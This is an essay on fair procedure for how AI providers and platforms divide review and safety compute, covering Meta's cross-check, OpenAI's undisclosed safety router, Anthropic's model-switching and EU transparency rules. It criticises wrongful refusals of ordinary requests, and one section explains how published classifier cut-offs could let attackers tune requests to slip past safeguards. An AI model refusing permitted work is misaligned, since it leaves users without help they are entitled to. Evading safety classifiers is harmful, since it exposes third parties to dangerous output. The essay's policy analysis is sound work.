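Some people get better treatment because of who they are. Under its *cross-check* programme, Meta gave posts by certain Facebook and Instagram users, including politicians, celebrities and business partners, extra review before removing them. It could remove an ordinary user's post after a single decision. The Wall Street Journal revealed the programme's scale in 2021, and Meta then asked for an opinion from its Oversight Board, which it had set up to review its moderation.

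Meta had a reasonable argument for reviewing some posts a second time. It moderates so many posts that even a low error rate means many wrongful removals, and wrongly silencing a head of state or a major newspaper affects everyone who wants to read them. A company can't carefully review everything, and the number of people a mistake would affect is relevant to choosing which posts get more care.

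The Board's December 2022 opinion accepted that some system of this kind could be justified, but concluded that cross-check mainly served Meta's business interests. Reviews took more than five days on average, and posts that broke the rules usually stayed up in the meantime. In 2019, for example, the programme's protection against wrongful removals kept up intimate images that a famous footballer had posted without the consent of the woman in them, and millions of people saw them.

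The Board recommended separating users whose speech matters to the public, such as journalists and human rights defenders, from users who matter to Meta commercially. It wanted commercial partners to lose their special treatment if they repeatedly broke the rules. It also wanted Meta to hide the most harmful posts during the review.

AI providers could easily end up doing something similar. If a chatbot wrongly refuses a senator or a large corporate customer, the company will hear about it, and it may respond by sending such accounts' blocked requests to a stronger model or a human reviewer. The teacher with the question about flu vaccines would get no second review for the same mistake. Requests from a well-known account can also be harmful, because people can share or steal accounts. A provider that offers a second review can protect third parties by withholding the answer until the review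 is finished, even if an important customer has to wait.

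## Fair procedure: published rules, reasons and appeal

Until 2021, few people outside Meta knew the extent of its cross-check programme, so the users it left out could hardly object. People who disagree about whether a senator's posts deserve a second review may still agree that a company should say who gets one, explain why and listen to complaints. Similarly, people may agree on a fair procedure for dividing compute even if they disagree about whether to maximise total benefit, give priority to the worst off or guarantee everyone a minimum. Each of these principles has reasonable defenders, and a provider can't wait for them to agree before it starts routing requests between models.

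### Agreeing on how to decide

Health services have the same problem. Norman Daniels and the psychiatrist James Sabin responded with *accountability for reasonableness*, a set of conditions for fair decisions about scarce treatment. They developed it with American health maintenance organisations in mind, which are insurers that also organise their members' care. According to *Does accountability for reasonableness work?*, which plans a study of local health purchasers in England, their premise is that people can agree on a fair process more easily than on principles. *Priority setting in developing countries health care institutions*, about a Ugandan hospital, describes the four conditions:

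- *Publicity*: the public can see both the decisions and the reasons for them.
- *Relevance*: the decisions rest on reasons that fair-minded people can agree are relevant. Fair-minded people are those who want to cooperate on terms they can justify to one another.
- *Revision and appeal*: people can challenge a decision, and the decision-makers can change it in response.
- *Enforcement*: voluntary or public regulation makes sure that the process works this way.

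Suppose an insurer won't pay for an expensive new drug. It would have to publish that decision and explain, for instance, that the money helps more patients elsewhere. A patient whose doctor has new evidence could ask the insurer to reconsider, and someone would have to check that it did. The patient may still go without the drug, but she would know the reason and could dispute it.

*Evaluating healthcare priority setting at the meso level* found that 12 of 16 evaluations of priority setting used the framework. Eleven of the 16 covered only the process, so they couldn't show whether the decisions had good consequences.

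That is also the main criticism of the framework. A committee can meet all four conditions and still neglect a disease that its members will never get. Somebody also has to judge which reasons are relevant. *Public involvement in the priority setting activities* describes a programme to shorten waiting times in Ontario in which experts made the decisions without the public. Nobody could tell whether the public would have picked the same reasons, so the programme only partly met the relevance condition.

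*Ethical priority setting for universal health coverage* concludes that countries need both a fair process and substantive criteria, including priority to the worse off. The same seems true of compute. A provider that ran no safety checks in Hausa would treat Hausa speakers unjustly even if it published its reasons and answered every complaint. A fair process is more useful for questions with several defensible answers, such as how much extra compute a hard request should get.

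### Switching models without telling users

In late September 2025, a few weeks after OpenAI announced its plan for people in acute distress, subscribers noticed that ChatGPT was answering some of their messages with a model they hadn't chosen. The Decoder reported that ChatGPT didn't notify them of the switch. Users identified a model called "gpt-5-chat-safety" and apparently a second one, "gpt-5-a-t-mini", for requests that might be illegal.

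*Analysis of a Previously Undisclosed Safety Router in OpenAI's GPT Models*, by a user called lex-au, found that questions about the chatbot's own persona also triggered a switch. In one example, the user asked how the views of "the language model" differed from those of "Nexus", a persona. Outsiders can show this way that a switch happened, but they can only guess at the rule behind it.

In the statement Willison reproduced, Nick Turley then confirmed that routing happened message by message and said ChatGPT would tell users which model was active "when asked".

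OpenAI only partly met the publicity condition. It had announced a plan for acute distress, but the router covered much more, and heise online's *ChatGPT changes model for sensitive topics* noted that nobody knew how sensitive a topic had to be to trigger a switch. Naming the model on request helps only people who already suspect a switch, and they would have to keep asking because the model could change with every message.

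Most people would probably accept danger to life as a relevant reason for switching. Switching because someone asked about a persona is harder to justify. OpenAI may have had a good reason, since some delusions centre on the chatbot itself, but users had to guess that reason.

Users also had no obvious way to appeal. In a thread on OpenAI's forum, *GPT model switching and lock to "restricted version of GPT‑5" without consent?*, a subscriber complained that they could not lock a chat to GPT-4o and asked whether OpenAI planned an opt-out. Nobody outside the company could check whether the router followed OpenAI's rule.

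OpenAI retired GPT-4o from ChatGPT in February 2026, after announcing that it would. This was a bigger loss for people attached to the model than an occasional switch to another model, but the procedure was better because they knew what was happening and who had decided it.

### What users can find out now

Anthropic's *Why Claude switched models in your conversation* describes a more open arrangement for Claude Opus 5 and Opus 5.5. If a classifier flags a request, such as one about offensive hacking, Claude reruns it on a less capable model. The user sees a notice, and a label on the answer names the model that wrote it. If users turn switching off, a flagged request pauses the conversation and they choose what to do next.

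The page lists the kinds of request that trigger a switch, but not the "account trust signals" that Anthropic says it also considers, so users can't tell whether their own history played a part. Anthropic also says that false alarms are rarest in biology and two other categories, but gives no rates. To discourage organised attacks, it bills for requests in those categories even if it blocks them before Claude writes anything. A biologist may therefore pay for a wrongful refusal and have no way to find out how often this happens.

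Anthropic invites feedback on wrongful blocks, but it doesn't promise a decision on each one. Life-science organisations can apply for access with fewer restrictions. A schoolteacher with one question about flu vaccines is unlikely to qualify, although Anthropic says ordinary educational questions should get through.

A normal appeal would take too long for most users, who want an answer within minutes. A provider could offer a button that sends a blocked request straight to a stronger checking model. The provider could also use complaints to revise the rule, which would help people who never press the button.

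An appeal procedure works only if somebody reads the complaints. The Center for Countering Digital Hate's *OpenAI fails to respond to 19 out of 20 reports* describes a September 2025 test that used an account for a fictitious 13-year-old in Ireland. The researchers reported 20 harmful answers and in two weeks got one reply, which didn't identify the report it was about. This was a small test by a campaign group, and it concerned harmful answers rather than routing, but it suggests that a reporting form alone is a weak appeal procedure.

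An appeal procedure can't help people who never learn that a weaker model answered them or that a safeguard failed, so their cases have to be found through measurement.

### Counting moderators by language

Social media companies faced similar complaints about content moderation. The New York Times reported that 87% of Facebook's budget for time spent classifying misinformation went to the United States, although North Americans made up only about 10% of its daily users. Facebook objected that this left out its outside fact-checkers, most of whom worked elsewhere. Users in other countries learned of the imbalance only because Frances Haugen, a former Facebook employee, leaked internal documents in 2021.

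The European Union's *Digital Services Act* (2022) requires companies to publish some of this information. Its strictest rules apply to online platforms and search engines with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU. Article 42, reproduced in Prighter's *Chapter 3 (Art. 11 — 48)*, requires platforms of this size to report how many human moderators they use for each official EU language, and what training and language skills those moderators have. They must also report the accuracy of their automated moderation for each language.

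X's first report, in late 2023, listed 2,294 moderators for English and one for Dutch. These numbers don't prove that X handled Dutch posts badly, since it also uses software and most posts need no review. But after the report, Dutch users could ask X why it had only one moderator for their language.

The law has two weaknesses that matter to anyone copying it. It covers only official languages, which leaves out Arabic and Turkish, though millions of people in the EU speak them. A count of moderators, like a count of tokens, also measures effort rather than results, so the accuracy figures are more useful.

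Companies can also report bad figures. *Disarranged Harmonization of Transparency Reporting by Social Media Platforms* (Trujillo, Tessa and Cresci, 2026) checked the eight largest social media platforms' first reports on the EU's common templates, which cover the second half of 2025. All eight had problems with formatting, timeliness, consistency and completeness. YouTube reported 47 million monthly users in the Netherlands, about 1.65 times the country's residents, businesses and monthly foreign tourists combined. Companies could make similar mistakes in their error rates, so someone should check those too.

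### Does any law require this of chatbots?

No major AI law now in force appears to require published rules, reasons and appeal for how providers divide safety and quality compute. The closest is the Digital Services Act, which isn't specifically about AI. The European Commission designated ChatGPT as a very large online search engine under the Act on 31 August 2026, according to its *Commission designates ChatGPT, Reddit, Roblox under Digital Services Act*. OpenAI has until January 2027 to meet the extra duties, which include assessing and reducing risks to users' well-being and fundamental rights.

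Those duties don't include the breakdown by language. DFRLab's *Learning more about platforms from the first Digital Services Act transparency disclosures* (2023) states that search engines also have to report moderators by language, but Article 42 requires this only of platforms. Lorente and Gardhouse (2026), in *Between search and platform*, argue that ChatGPT is a hybrid of search engine and platform, partly because users can build and share custom versions of it. If the Commission also designated ChatGPT as a very large platform, OpenAI would have to publish the breakdown.

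It is also unclear how much of ChatGPT the designation covers. Vermeulen and Lemoine (2026), in *What ChatGPT's DSA Designation Means for OpenAI and the EU*, point out that the designation rests on web search, which many conversations never use. They think OpenAI may have to assess the chat function as a "related system". Approved researchers will be able to request data on serious risks, and this data could prove more useful than the public reports.

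Even a full breakdown might omit routing and refusals, because the Act defines content moderation as action against material that users provide. That definition fits closing an account or blocking a shared conversation, but it hardly fits a model that declines to answer or a router that picks a weaker model.

OpenAI's reports so far show how little a company can disclose under the existing rules. In its report for 2024, under the heading on accuracy and error rates, OpenAI wrote that a new moderation model had improved by 42% on an internal test, and that the improvement held in 98% of the languages tested. These gains are not error rates, and performance in a language can improve a lot and still be far behind. OpenAI's *2025 EU Digital Services Act Transparency Report Cover Letter* has two sentences on automated tools and refers readers to separate data files for the figures. OpenAI's *Trust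 & transparency* page lists 126,597 reports to America's child protection hotline in the first half of 2026, but no rates of routing or refusal.

Laws on AI itself do even less to address such gaps. Raman, Shen and colleagues find in *Disclosure and Evaluation as Fairness Interventions for General-Purpose AI* that new AI rules are much less specific about fairness than about safety and security. The EU's AI Act has provisions against discrimination, but its criteria for high-risk systems emphasise health and safety. The accompanying code of practice for general-purpose models prioritises serious incidents over the combined effect of many slightly worse answers. American state laws on the most advanced models also focus on catastrophic risks.

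### What a useful report would contain

A provider that wanted to show how it treats different users could publish four figures for each language and price tier: the escalation rate, the quality of answers, the rate of under-protection and the rate of wrongful refusal. These are invented percentages for a provider with two plans:

| Language and plan | Escalated | Correct answers | Harmful answers | Wrongful refusals |
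|---|---|---|---|---|
| English, free | 10 | 84 | 0.6 | 0.5 |
| English, paid | 25 | 90 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Yoruba, free | 10 | 61 | 1.6 | 1.4 |
| Yoruba, paid | 25 | 70 | 1.3 | 1.4 |

The columns other than escalation rate show that Yoruba speakers who pay get fewer correct answers, more harmful answers and more wrongful refusals than English speakers who don't pay. If this provider published only escalation rates, it would seem to treat the two languages equally. Hossen and colleagues' test of equal quotas showed the same danger.

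The report has to include sample sizes. If the provider had tested 200 harmless requests on each free plan, it would have found one refusal in English and about three in Yoruba, a difference that could easily be chance. With 5,000 requests, it would have found 25 and 70, which is unlikely to be chance. Even then, the two Yoruba plans would have given 80 and 65 harmful answers, and that difference could still be chance. A provider that left out the sample size could present such a difference as a benefit of paying.

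Three tests of 5,000 requests each, run in each of 24 languages on each of two plans, come to 720,000 requests. That is well under half the number of answers Zhang, Patel and colleagues collected for their audit of safety across languages, so the compute is affordable. Paying native speakers to write or check the questions would cost more.

The tests should go through the whole product and use the same questions in every language. Real traffic is still useful for measuring the escalation rate, if the report keeps it separate from the test results. An outside auditor could withhold some questions so that the provider can't train its models on them.

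A provider knows a user's language and price tier without asking anything personal, but not their race, disability or immigration status. Raman and colleagues want companies to collect more data on the groups their users belong to, but they warn that such records can expose people to surveillance. They suggest keeping the data apart from other systems and showing it only to auditors and public agencies. To test dialects without collecting such data, a provider can pay speakers to rewrite test questions.

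### Does publicity help people evade safeguards?

Providers have a good reason to keep some details secret. If a provider announced that its first check escalates biology requests with a risk score above 0.3, attackers could rewrite their requests until they scored 0.29, far more quickly than by trial and error against a system that doesn't show its scores.

A provider can publish error rates without publishing scores or cut-offs. Knowing that a classifier wrongly blocks 1.4% of harmless requests in Yoruba doesn't help anyone get a harmful one past it. Anthropic already names the types of hacking request that can trigger a switch, and apparently doesn't think this gives too much away. Users worked out part of the behaviour of OpenAI's router within days or weeks, so secrecy didn't protect it for long.

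The reply is weaker for under-protection. If a table shows weak safeguards against weapons requests in one language, attackers learn which language to use. Determined attackers can find this out by trying several languages, but that is a poor reason to make it easier for them. The provider could publish the worst rate without naming the language, give the full table to a regulator, and name the language after fixing the problem. The Digital Services Act has a similar rule for risk assessments and audits. Companies can cut sensitive passages from the public version, but they must send the complete report to the authorities and explain the cuts.

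This exception shouldn't cover everything a company calls safety. Publishing those rates would be of little use to attackers and would greatly help crisis services that work in the least protected language, because someone thinking about suicide isn't looking for the language with the weakest protection. Rules for quality compute need even less secrecy. If people learn that a certain phrase gets them longer reasoning, some will overuse it, and the provider can limit its use. While the rule stays secret, the extra compute goes to the people who happen to discover it.

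Publishing rules without results can make people feel safer than they should. OpenAI promised alerts, for example, but they failed in the Youth AI Safety Institute's tests, and a parent who had read only the promise would not have known.

### Who owes what: the provider or the business that deploys the model

OpenAI both runs its models and offers ChatGPT to the public, so it can't pass these duties on to anyone. But many people reach a model through another business, such as a bank with a chatbot on its website. Raman and colleagues call the company that makes the model available the *provider* and the business that builds it into a product the *deployer*. They think most duties to test for fairness should fall on deployers, because fairness depends on how people use a model, which the provider often doesn't know. They want providers mainly to pay for research and to disclose which businesses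 use their models.

This is persuasive for a hiring tool, where only the employer knows the job, but less so for language. The provider chose the tokenizer, trained the model and set the safety classifiers, and it can count wrongful refusals in Yoruba without knowing whether a question came from a bank or a clinic. If a thousand small businesses each had to run 5,000 test requests in every language, most wouldn't do it, and the rest would repeat one another's work. The provider should therefore measure the four rates once and give them to its business customers.

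The deployer controls the rest. It picks a model, writes the standing instructions, may add its own filter or router, and decides which languages to advertise. If it invites customers to write in Yoruba, it should know how well the product works in Yoruba, including any filter or router it added. It also has to tell its users when a model or filter has changed or blocked an answer, because they may not know who the provider is.

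Anthropic's switching system shows how a duty can go unmet when it is split between an AI provider and the businesses that use its model. In Claude's apps, a flagged request goes to a less capable model by default, and the user sees a notice. Businesses that use the API, the interface for software developers, must set up the switch themselves. Until they do, their software receives only a signal that Claude has stopped. If a clinic's developer overlooks this step, a nurse may get an empty reply to a question that Claude's app would have passed to another model.

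Anthropic documents the signal, so much of the blame would fall on the clinic. But Anthropic could prevent the problem for everyone by making a clear refusal message the default. When something goes wrong, the nurse should be able to complain to the clinic, and the clinic should be able to get an explanation from Anthropic. Otherwise each company can blame the other for blocking the question.
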